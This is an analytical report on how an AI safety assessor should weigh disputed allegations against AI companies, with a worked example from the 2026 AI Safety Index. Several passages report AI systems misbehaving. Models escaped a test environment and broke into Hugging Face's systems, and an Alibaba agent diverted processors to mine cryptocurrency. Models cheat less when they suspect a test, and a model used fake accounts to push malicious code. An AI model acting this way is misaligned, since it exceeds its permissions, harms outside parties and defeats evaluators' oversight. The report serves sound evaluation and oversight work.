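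Interviews help explain what the records mean. The assessor should speak to people separately and ask them to show what they describe. For example, an engineer who says the company monitors its AI agents could open the monitoring system and show what happened to last week's alerts. The assessor should get the company's formal answer after the interviews, when they can ask about specific gaps and contradictions.

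Even assessors inside a company may not get everything they need. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI reports that the assessors couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

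### What each assurance level could settle

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. They call the cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration and cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests of several versions of a model through an external interface; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; intentional concealment |
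| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to model internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews across several teams | Months at least; $1 million or more | Negligence; broken policies in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
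| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

The paper doesn't sort allegations by level, but its descriptions suggest roughly the following.

| Allegation | Lowest level likely to confirm it if true | Lowest level likely to rule it out if untrue |
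|---|---|---|
| A model readily writes working attack code | AAL-1 | AAL-2 |
| The company skipped a promised test before a particular release | AAL-2 | AAL-2, if the records are genuine |
| The company published only its favourable test results | AAL-2 | AAL-3 |
| The company secretly trained a large model | AAL-3 | AAL-3 |
| The company falsified the records it gave its auditor | AAL-3 | AAL-4 |

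Clearing a company often takes more access than confirming an allegation, because a single record can prove that a failure occurred, but an auditor can't rule out failures by checking only a sample. The difference matters most when a company is accused of a cover-up. An auditor at AAL-2 assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it, so a clean AAL-2 audit is weak evidence against a claim that the company is hiding something.

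Assessors can check some claims without a full audit. An authentic email can confirm a secret training run, and a single log can show whether a test took place. A nonprofit that can't afford a $1 million audit can still ask for that log.

The access that companies have recently granted doesn't fit neatly into these levels. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The access was deeper than AAL-1 normally involves, but the exercise was much shorter and narrower than an AAL-2 audit. An assessor should therefore publish what it examined and for how long, as well as the level.

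### When a company refuses access

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, meaning they treat the refusal as a sign that the withheld evidence is unfavourable. They describe this as consistent with established practice and cite two financial auditing standards, the international *ISA 705 (Revised)* and the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, which applies to audits of US public companies.

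Those standards support something weaker. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705 (Revised May 2026)* (2026), the Irish version of the international standard, sets out the opinions an auditor can give when unable to approve the accounts. A problem is "material" if it is large enough to matter to readers, and "pervasive" if, broadly, it undermines the accounts as a whole.

| Reason for the opinion | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
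|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for a named problem. In an adverse opinion, the auditor states that the accounts do not give a fair picture, and can do so only after obtaining sufficient evidence. In a disclaimer, the auditor declines to give any opinion. Missing evidence can lead to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, but never to an adverse opinion.

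Under the American standard, the auditor should also ordinarily disclaim an opinion when a client significantly restricts an audit. If the auditor only qualifies its opinion, it must refer to the possible effects on the accounts and not to the restriction itself. Neither standard contains a presumption that the missing records are damaging.

Of the two standards, IAASA's comes closer to an adverse inference, with a remark that restrictions imposed by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk. That gives the auditor a reason to look harder elsewhere, or to consider whether to continue with the client, but it isn't a finding of fraud.

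Courts offer a better precedent, but they set a strict condition. If a party to a US federal lawsuit loses electronic records it should have kept, the judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable to that party, but only if the party intended to deprive the other side of them.

An AI assessor can treat a company's refusal to share records as one piece of evidence. Suppose companies refuse to share damaging records 60% of the time and harmless ones 30% of the time, because their lawyers and security staff are often cautious about sharing anything. A refusal then doubles the odds that the allegation is true, raising a 30% estimate to 46%, which is well below an illustrative 75% threshold for a downgrade.

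A narrower request makes a refusal more informative. If the assessor asks for one log and offers to read it at the company's office under a confidentiality agreement, the company has fewer innocent reasons to refuse. Suppose it would now refuse only 10% of the time if the log were harmless, but still 60% of the time if it were damaging. A refusal would raise the same 30% estimate to 72%. The assessor should ask for the reason, as GovAI recommends, because a legal ban on sharing the log would be a much better justification than a general policy of secrecy.

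The auditing standards are also a good guide to what the assessor should do next. IAASA requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction, then take the matter to the board and look for other ways to get the evidence. If these steps fail and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor must withdraw where the law and circumstances allow, or otherwise disclaim an opinion. It must still report any other problems it knows about that would have changed its opinion, so a company can't hide a failure the auditor already knows about by refusing access to everything else.

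An assessor grading safety should mark a topic "not assessed" if the missing evidence affects only that topic, and withhold the overall grade if it affects most topics. A company with terrible test results would rather have "not assessed" than an F, so it could benefit from withholding them. The assessor can reduce this benefit by giving no credit for safeguards that the company won't demonstrate, even if this lowers the overall grade. It should tell readers that the company didn't show it had run the tests, not that the company didn't run them.

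### When a model suspects a test

Direct testing can also mislead, because AI models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. UK AISI described its latest results on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

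*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted a transcript only if readings of the model's internal state linked its awareness of a test to a particular choice. cheema complains that the company published little about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour.

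A model's belief that it is being tested can have a large effect on its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task on which they tended to cheat, then added a line telling them it was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls the results tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

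Suppose an assessor thinks it 30% likely that a model cheats on about a third of a certain kind of task, and 70% likely that it never cheats. The assessor runs ten tests and sees no cheating. If a cheating model would also cheat in 34% of tests, the ten clean runs reduce the 30% estimate to less than 1%. If it would recognise tests and cheat in only 7% of them, the same runs reduce the estimate only to 17%, which is still above a 10% threshold for a watch notice.

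Knowing that it is being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Companies could use this to dismiss any bad result. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and often attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that real people would be harmed. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An assessor should therefore usually give more weight to bad behaviour in a test than to good behaviour.

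A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that counting how often models mention being tested may be unreliable. Evaluators can also disagree about why a model behaved well. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic differed over whether newer models had improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

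More realistic tests help, but mainly with routine work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models could hardly tell AISI's real coding sessions from ones its testing software had produced on ordinary tasks. When prompted, however, they could distinguish real use from tests of whether they would sabotage safety research. Logs of real use avoid this problem if the model has no reason to suspect a test, so assessors have another reason to ask for them.

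Sometimes an evaluator can't reach a conclusion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was being tested. This is equivalent to an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, and it was more honest than reporting a good result that the evaluator didn't trust.

### How to write a watch notice

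A watch notice should tell readers what happened, what the assessor has confirmed and what will happen next. Here is an example for an invented company:

> **Watch notice, March 3, 2027.** Northfield AI's testing grade, currently B, is under review. On March 1, a newspaper reported that Northfield released its N4 model without running a biological weapons test. The assessor has confirmed that Northfield's safety framework requires this test before release, but not whether Northfield ran it. The grade has not changed, and this notice is not a finding against the company. The assessor will keep the B if original records show that Northfield completed the test before release, and will lower the grade to D if the evidence shows that it did not. If Northfield withholds the records and the assessor cannot settle the question another way, the assessor will replace the grade with "not assessed" and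 explain why. The assessor will publish its decision by June 1. Northfield replied, "We completed every required test before releasing N4," but has not yet provided the records.

The notice names a specific claim because a phrase like "safety concerns at Northfield" would invite readers to imagine something worse. It also separates what the framework requires from what the company did. Both auditing standards reject "subject to" in a qualified opinion because the phrase isn't clear or forceful enough. An assessor should likewise avoid hints such as "questions remain", and shouldn't write "refused to deny" when the company hasn't replied yet.

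Stating the possible outcomes in advance makes it harder for the assessor to change its standard later. The assessor can also publish a notice of a possible upgrade. If a company announces that it has fixed a weakness, for example, the assessor can specify in the notice what the company must show for its grade to rise.

AISI handled its July incident in much this way. It discovered the unauthorised activity on July 28 and published a report on August 4, while many questions were still open. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and said that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designed the tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that AISI had made these changes and could resume most testing. Järviniemi and colleagues' deeper investigation came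 out on October 23. AISI was investigating its own systems and already had the logs, so an outside assessor would find it hard to move this fast.

### The company's reply and corrections

The assessor should show the company the proposed notice before publishing it. IAASA requires auditors to do this when they expect to modify an opinion, so that the board knows the reasons, can confirm or dispute the facts, and can provide further information. A day or two is usually enough time to respond to a watch notice, and the company can have longer for a proposed downgrade.

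A company's right to reply does not include a right to approve the text. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the company's objections and, where appropriate, publishing them with the auditor's response. For reports from inside a company, GovAI would let the developer remove narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether the missing text mattered to the evaluator's conclusions. An unresolved disagreement can go to arbitration, but the notice shouldn't have to wait for the result.

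If a claim proves untrue, the assessor should publish a correction as prominently as the original notice, send it to the same people, and link to it from every copy of the notice the assessor controls. The old notice should stay online with a clear label, because deleting it would make the assessor's record look better than it was.

The assessor should also state in the correction whether it made a mistake. Suppose it correctly reported that it couldn't confirm a newspaper's story, and the story turned out to be false. The notice was a false alarm, but the assessor's statements were accurate. If the assessor instead misread the company's framework, it should admit the error.

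### Routine changes and the FDA's list

An assessor may also need to review a grade when nobody has accused the company of anything. For this, Brundage and colleagues suggest "live certification", in which each certification would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, along with the changes that would require a new review. After such a change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certification while it checks the effect.

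The paper also warns auditors against over-reacting. If a company made one change a week and each change triggered a 30-day review, it would always have at least four reviews open. Readers would soon ignore them, and the company would have less reason to report changes early. The assessor could log minor changes without a public flag and flag only changes such as a new model, a weaker filter or permission for an AI agent to use new tools. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

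The flag should look different from a watch notice about an allegation, so that readers can tell immediately that "This grade applies to N4, and Northfield has since released N5" doesn't suggest wrongdoing.

Drug regulators have long published warnings before knowing the cause of a problem. Under a 2007 law, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a quarterly list of potential safety signals from its database of reported side effects. Patients, doctors and manufacturers can file reports without proving that a drug caused the problem. The FDA explains that listing a drug doesn't mean the agency has found a causal link, or that doctors should stop prescribing it. The agency later adds what it decided, such as to change the drug's label or take no action.

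An AI assessor could publish a similar list of credible but weak claims that it is examining. An entry in a regular list is less dramatic than a separate announcement, and readers can see what became of earlier claims. But three months is too long to wait to publish a strong claim about an urgent danger, so the assessor would still need individual notices. The assessor also has less power than the FDA, which can require a manufacturer to study a risk further. An AI company can decline to help, and the claim about it might stay unresolved for years.

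### Defamation and confidential referral

A company that objects to a notice may sue for defamation. Attributing the claim to a newspaper isn't enough protection, because someone who repeats a false accusation can generally be liable for it too.

US defamation law is fairly favourable to assessors. A company that counts as a public figure must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled against the loudspeaker maker Bose, which had sued over an inaccurate description in a *Consumer Reports* review, because the evidence didn't meet that standard. An assessor that keeps a dated record of its checks and publishes the company's reply will be much harder to portray as reckless. In England, a company must show serious financial loss, but the publisher must then prove the statement true or rely on another defence,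 such as the public interest.

Legal caution can also make notices less useful. A Colorado school district sued Moody's over an article that gave the district's bonds a negative outlook and mentioned "ongoing financial pressures". In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Moody's, partly because these statements were too vague to prove false. An assessor's lawyers may therefore prefer vague wording, but then readers can't tell what the problem is and the company has nothing specific to answer. A better way to reduce the legal risk is to publish only precise statements that the assessor can support, and have a lawyer check them.

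Some claims should go to a regulator before the assessor publishes anything. A notice that describes an unfixed security weakness could help attackers, and some details could expose a source. IAASA's text requires auditors of companies such as listed firms to report anything that may lead them to refuse an opinion or to issue an adverse or qualified one. An AI assessor may have no such duty, and its contract with the company may forbid disclosure. Before signing, the assessor should therefore insist on an exception for reports to regulators.

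GovAI recommends taking serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and particularly serious ones to the government if that fails. This order works well for problems that the company would want to fix, but it is wrong if senior managers are accused of destroying evidence, because the assessor would be warning the people it suspects. Auditors face a similar difficulty, and IAASA doesn't require them to report a restriction to the board if every board member also helps to manage the company.

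After making a referral, the assessor should set a date for deciding whether it can safely publish, because the regulator may never reply. The assessor should normally keep the referral itself confidential, since many readers would take "reported to the authorities" to mean that the company had broken the law.

### Closing a notice on time

Leaving notices open too long is unfair to innocent companies and makes the notices less useful to readers. Suppose an assessor covers nine companies and issues six notices a year, each about a different company. If each notice stays open for 90 days, one or two companies will be on watch at any time. If each stays open for a year, six of the nine will be, and readers will learn little from the label.

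The assessor could set a 90-day limit and allow one extension, but only if it publishes what it has learned and what it is still waiting for. Someone who didn't work on the original notice should approve the extension, because staff who opened a notice may be reluctant to admit that it led nowhere.

At the final deadline, the assessor should keep the grade, change it or mark the topic "not assessed". Missing evidence shouldn't automatically clear the company, because the company could then get cleared by delaying. The assessor has to consider why the evidence is missing. PCAOB's standard distinguishes evidence that doesn't exist yet from evidence that exists, or once did, but that the auditor couldn't get. If a company has withheld or deleted its test logs, "not assessed" is appropriate. If the answer depends on a court ruling two years away, the assessor can keep the grade, list the claim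 as unresolved and lift the notice, then issue a new notice if stronger evidence appears.

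## Disputed claims in the 2026 AI Safety Index: a worked example

The reviewers who graded nine AI companies for the summer 2026 AI Safety Index saw several serious claims that the companies disputed or had not answered. Four of these are a good test of the procedure: an exposed database at DeepSeek, the alleged military ties of Alibaba and of Z.ai, and a reported link between Claude and a missile strike on a school. The probabilities and the thresholds (10% for a watch notice and 75% for a downgrade) are illustrative.

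The Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition on its homepage on December 2, 2026, so it was apparently still the latest.

### How the institute handled evidence

The Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3 and preferred companies' own documents to secondary reporting wherever possible. It used investigative journalism and a 35-question company survey to find practices that companies had not disclosed. This preference for company documents makes sense for a safety policy, since the company wrote it, but works less well for an accident. The company has the best records of an accident but also the most reason to play it down.

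Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew about and could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades to get a score for each of six domains, then averaged the six. It published a summary of the reviewers' comments but kept their individual grades confidential.

The two new indicators were both in the Current Harms domain. "Major Safety Incidents & Response" covers publicly reported incidents involving serious actual or potential harm, and how the company responded. "Military Use of AI" covers defence work and the safeguards around it. The institute describes the domain as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes", a description that is hard to apply to unproven claims.

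A company that reporters follow closely will also have a longer incident record. But the reviewers didn't simply penalize companies for disclosing incidents. Alibaba researchers had published a paper describing how an experimental AI agent, without any instruction, opened a connection to an outside computer during training and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it".

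| Claim | Source | Company's reply | Status on June 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek left a database open to anyone | Wiz, a cloud security company | None | DeepSeek had closed the database in early 2025 |
| Alibaba supports Chinese military operations against US targets | A White House memo, reported by the Financial Times | "Completely false" | Unresolved |
| Z.ai advances China's military modernisation | A US Commerce Department decision | "Strongly disagrees" | Decision published, evidence not |
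| Claude may have helped to target a school in Minab, Iran | The Washington Post | Neither confirmed nor denied | US military investigation under way |

The first three entries may have changed since June, so an assessor would have to recheck them before acting. The Minab case has certainly changed since then.

### DeepSeek's exposed database

In January 2025, Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of DeepSeek's databases without a password. It held more than a million records, including users' chats in plain text and access keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek had no security contact, so Wiz sent its warning to many email addresses and to LinkedIn profiles it had guessed. DeepSeek never replied, but the database was closed to outsiders within about half an hour.

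Wiz's report rates roughly B2 on the Admiralty scale, meaning a usually reliable source and a probably true report. Wiz sells security services and benefits from publicity, but it published details under its own name, and a false report would have hurt its business. The quick closure fits the claim well, but the reported timing probably also comes from Wiz, so it isn't independent corroboration.

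Suppose that between 90% and 98% of detailed disclosures by established security companies prove accurate. The whole range is above 75%, so an assessor could lower DeepSeek's grade for data protection. Someone who trusted Wiz less and put the figure at 80% would do the same. The claim that criminals copied the data is separate. The index gives no evidence for it, so the assessor should only log it.

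The exposure was already 16 months old at the cut-off, so a current grade should depend on whether DeepSeek has improved its practices since then. An assessor could check one part of this in a few minutes: whether the company now publishes a security contact.

### The White House memo on Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo claiming that Alibaba gave the Chinese military technical support for "operations" against targets in the United States. The newspaper said it could not independently verify the claim. Alibaba called the claims false and the leak a "malicious PR operation" meant to undermine a US-China trade deal.

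The Financial Times is a good source for the memo's existence, but an authentic memo proves only that officials made the claim. An assessor with no record of how often such memos are accurate should grade the claim itself F3, which means that the source's reliability can't be judged and the content is possibly true.

Suppose staff gave the claim a 10% to 30% probability before seeing the memo, and think such a memo is 1.5 to 3 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false. Alibaba's flat denial multiplies the odds by 0.84, the factor used earlier. The resulting probability is 12% to 52%, which justifies a watch notice but not a downgrade.

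The starting point matters at the lower end. Someone who started at 5% and used the ratio of 1.5 would end up at about 7% and only log the claim.

The assessor could set the upper end of the range too high by counting the same evidence twice. In October 2025 the deputy defence secretary, Stephen Feinberg, told Congress that the Pentagon had concluded Alibaba belonged on its list of companies aiding the Chinese military. If the assessor treats his statement as independent and as strong as the memo, the range becomes 17% to 76%, and the assessor's most suspicious member would vote to downgrade. But the Pentagon and the White House may well have relied on the same intelligence. Aiding the military is also a much broader claim than supporting operations against American targets.

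A notice issued in mid-November 2025, with a 90-day limit and one extension, would have expired in mid-May 2026. The assessor probably still could not have settled the question, so by June 3 it should have kept the grade and listed the claim as unresolved. The institute's entry comes close to this.

### Z.ai and the Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai and ten affiliated organisations to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The department said it listed them because they advance China's military modernisation through AI research. Z.ai replied that the decision lacked a factual basis.

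Z.ai's listing is a verified finding, because anyone can read it in the Federal Register. The reason for the listing needs its own estimate. US export rules require only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation acts against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. That is closer to the standard for a police stop than for a civil verdict. The US government also competes with China in AI. Still, several departments take part in these decisions, so a listing should count for more than a leaked memo. A rating of C3 seems fair for the stated reason.

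If staff start from the same range of 10% to 30%, use a ratio of 2 to 5 for the listing and apply the same factor for the denial, they get a probability of 16% to 64%. To reach 75% from 30%, they would have to think the listing more than eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. But someone who started at 50% would reach 81% with a ratio of 5. A reviewer who already distrusts Chinese AI companies could therefore downgrade Z.ai on evidence that leaves a colleague undecided.

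An assessor also has to decide what the claim would show about safety if it were true. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. If working for a military lowers a grade, those undisputed contracts should count for more than an allegation about Z.ai. If the grade depends on safeguards, the obvious step is to ask Z.ai what limits it sets for military customers. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the institute's survey, but none of the survey's four sections was about military use.

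The assessor should report the listing as a fact and the reason for it as unresolved, leave the grade unchanged, and send Z.ai the question.

### Claude and the Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The index puts the deaths at 175 to 180, mostly girls aged 7 to 12. US forces were using the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and targeting platform from the software company Palantir that included Claude.

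"Claude was involved in the strike" combines several claims, some much better supported than others. There is good evidence that the US military used Claude in the campaign. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used it for purposes including target identification. The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that the military's own investigation had made a preliminary finding that the missile was American. It is much less certain that Claude helped select this particular school, or that an error by Claude caused the strike.

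On those last two claims, the Post's reporting, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), raised a question about AI's role without answering it. The Times reported that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. According to Gizmodo, anonymous officials told the Times that AI was "unlikely" to be the cause. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. These accounts concern the cause of the mistake, so they don't rule out that Claude passed along a bad target someone else had created.

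All of this came out before the cut-off. The institute cites the Times story but writes in its entry only that "controversy remains about causes and responsibility". It omits the officials' view that AI was an unlikely cause, which a reviewer would surely have wanted to know.

Suppose the claim is that Claude's output helped to put the school on the list of targets. It rates B3 because the Post is usually reliable and the claim is possible. A fairly high starting range of 30% to 60% is reasonable because the military used Claude so widely. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Suppose also that officials would be half as likely to blame humans if the claim were true. The probability then falls to 43% for a reader who starts at 60% and treats the two reports as coming from the same circle of officials, and to just below 10% for one who starts at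 30% and treats them as independent. Most of that range supports a watch notice.

The claim that Claude's own error caused the strike should start at a lower probability, perhaps 5% to 20%, and the officials' statements bear on it more directly. With a likelihood ratio of 0.3 for the two reports together, the probability falls to between 2% and 7%. The assessor should log the claim and leave it out of the notice.

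Later reports differed on AI's role in the strike. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019 in a note that nobody saw. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. In Erfan's (2026) summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, officials involved in the review named overreliance on AI as one of several causes, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts, though the headline mentions only AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials said in November that AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed. Both accounts can be right, since people can rely too heavily on a system that works as designed.

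If the September report multiplies the odds that Claude was involved by 1.5 to 3, the probability range rises to 14% to 69%. Multiplying the odds by 4 would raise the top of the range to exactly 75%. But the lower multipliers are easier to defend, because Claude was only one part of Maven and overreliance on "AI" need not mean reliance on Claude.

The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. On May 19 the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By mid-October the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).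 Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) credits Bloomberg for the news and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months. An assessor shouldn't count this delay as evidence against Anthropic, because Anthropic doesn't control the report.

A watch notice opened on March 11, with one extension, would have expired on September 7. The assessor would have listed the claim as unresolved, then opened a new notice when Bloomberg's findings appeared about two weeks later. If the new notice opened on September 20, its next deadline would be December 19, and the assessor should check for the Pentagon's report before then.

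It could act sooner on what Anthropic has already conceded. When Bloomberg asked about the strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used Claude, and added that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision. The institute quotes this in its introduction but not in either of its entries on Minab.

Anthropic forbids the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. If the company can't see how the military uses the model, it can't tell whether the military respects those limits. An assessor should ask whether anyone at Anthropic could examine the records or whether secrecy rules prevented it. If nobody could, the assessor can lower the grade for military safeguards even without knowing why the missiles hit the school.

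### Which conclusions depend on the thresholds

The thresholds are as uncertain as the probabilities, so the table also includes a 40% threshold for notices, in case notices drive customers away, and a 50% threshold for downgrades, in case both kinds of error are equally harmful.

| Claim | Illustrative range | Notice at 10%, downgrade at 75% | Notice at 40%, downgrade at 75% | Notice at 10%, downgrade at 50% |
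|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek left a database open | 90% to 98% | Downgrade | Downgrade | Downgrade |
| Alibaba supports operations against US targets | 12% to 52% | Notice | Log or notice | Notice or downgrade |
| Z.ai advances military modernisation | 16% to 64% | Notice | Log or notice | Notice or downgrade |
| Claude helped to select the school, as of June | 10% to 43% | Notice, narrowly | Log or notice | Notice, narrowly |
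| Claude helped to select the school, after September | 14% to 69% | Notice | Log or notice | Notice or downgrade |
| Claude's error caused the strike | 2% to 7% | Log | Log | Log |

Only the DeepSeek finding and the claim about Claude's error lead to the same action under all three sets of thresholds. For the other claims, an assessor that hadn't fixed its thresholds beforehand could choose thresholds that produced the answer it wanted.

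### What the labels tell readers

The institute deserves credit for labelling disputed claims at all. It warns reviewers that its entries on military use "differ in evidentiary strength". It puts the claims about Alibaba and Z.ai under the heading "Alleged Engagement (disputed by the company)", gives each company's denial, and notes that the Financial Times couldn't verify the memo. Reviewers who read these entries could hardly mistake the claims for established facts.

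This labeling is weak because it depends on whether the company objects, not on how good the evidence is. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its alleged military work, so the institute had no denial to report and listed under "Major Engagements" a US official's claim that DeepSeek had helped Chinese military and intelligence operations. That claim is no better supported than the one about Z.ai. A company can get the milder label just by denying the claim.

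The label also covers both a formal government decision and a leaked memo. Phrases such as "official decision, evidence unpublished" and "leaked memo, unverified" would be more informative. The institute labels the Minab claim inconsistently. It calls Claude's involvement "alleged" in the list of incidents, but puts the same claim under "Major Engagements" in the section on military use.

Qualifications tend to disappear as a claim spreads. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) kept the word "reportedly" in its headline. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states without qualification that Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack", although it is dated two days after the Times published the officials' view that AI was an unlikely cause. The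 institute used the same database, together with a notice from the company, for its entry on the theft of Mistral's source code. It should check such database entries against the original reports.

### How far an allegation could have moved a grade

Anthropic scored 2.66 overall, and a B- is worth 2.7. The scorecard appears to round down, so Anthropic received a C+. Readers can't tell how much the Minab allegation affected the score, but a deduction of only 0.04 could have lowered the grade from a B- to a C+.

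Current Harms is one of six equally weighted domains, so an extra 0.24 in that domain would have raised Anthropic's overall grade to a B-. If four reviewers graded the domain and one took off a full letter grade because of Minab, the domain score would have fallen by 0.25, and one reviewer's reading of an unconfirmed claim would have kept Anthropic from a B-. If all seven reviewers graded it, the same deduction would have lowered the overall score by only 0.024 and would not have changed the letter grade.

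The allegation can't have dominated the reviewers' thinking, because Anthropic's B- in Current Harms was the highest grade among the nine companies. But the institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, though several rivals also work with the Pentagon. The institute could measure the effect of the disputed entries by asking reviewers to grade each company first without them and then with them. It could then publish the average difference without revealing anyone's individual grades.

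Rounding causes a smaller problem for OpenAI, which scored 2.28. The scorecard gives it a C, the grade Axios reported, but the results text gives it a C+.

### Checking a sample of the lawsuit entries

| Case | Year given in the index | When the plaintiffs sued | Sources the institute cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI | 2026 | August 2025 | Lawsuit Informer, a website about lawsuits |
| Turner-Scott v. OpenAI | 2025 | Unconfirmed; the cited page is from 2026 | Lawsuit Informer |
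| Garcia v. Character Technologies | 2024 | October 2024 | The Verge, CBS News and a law firm's press release |
| Gavalas v. Google | 2026 | By early March 2026 | The Guardian |
| New Mexico v. Meta | None | December 2023 | The Guardian, Wired and the state's press release |

At least one of the five has the wrong year. This matters because the index tracks companies over time, and a 2025 lawsuit labelled 2026 looks like a new problem. The institute also dates a cyberattack on DeepSeek to January 2026 but links to a Reuters story from January 2025. It dates a Chinese agency's finding that Z.ai's chatbot collected too much personal data to 2025 in one place and 2026 in another.

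The sources could also be better. The Raine complaint is public, so the institute could have cited it instead of a secondary website for the family's allegations. In the Character.AI entry, the institute cites a September 2025 press release after a sentence about a 2026 settlement. The release is too early to support that sentence, although the Verge story does cover the settlement. New Mexico's press release is less of a concern as a source for the jury's ruling against Meta, because anyone can confirm a verdict, but the winning side will describe it in its own favour.

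An error in the incident list may have affected how reviewers saw two companies. The list attributes detailed survey answers about emergency planning to Alibaba, which didn't return the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, which did return it and whose incident response the institute praises elsewhere.

These mistakes affect companies in several countries and don't suggest bias. A second person could catch most of them in an afternoon by opening every link and comparing the dates.

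### What a twice-yearly schedule means for new events

The institute's fixed schedule lets reviewers judge every company on evidence from the same period. It also allows time to confirm or correct early reports, but reviewers benefit only if the entry includes the later information, and the Minab entry did not.

The disadvantage is the delay. About five weeks passed between the June 3 cut-off and publication in early July. If cut-offs are six months apart and publication always takes that long, a new event will take about four months on average to affect a grade, and about seven at worst. In the earlier illustrative calculation, a claim that was 80% likely to be true warranted a watch notice within about two days.

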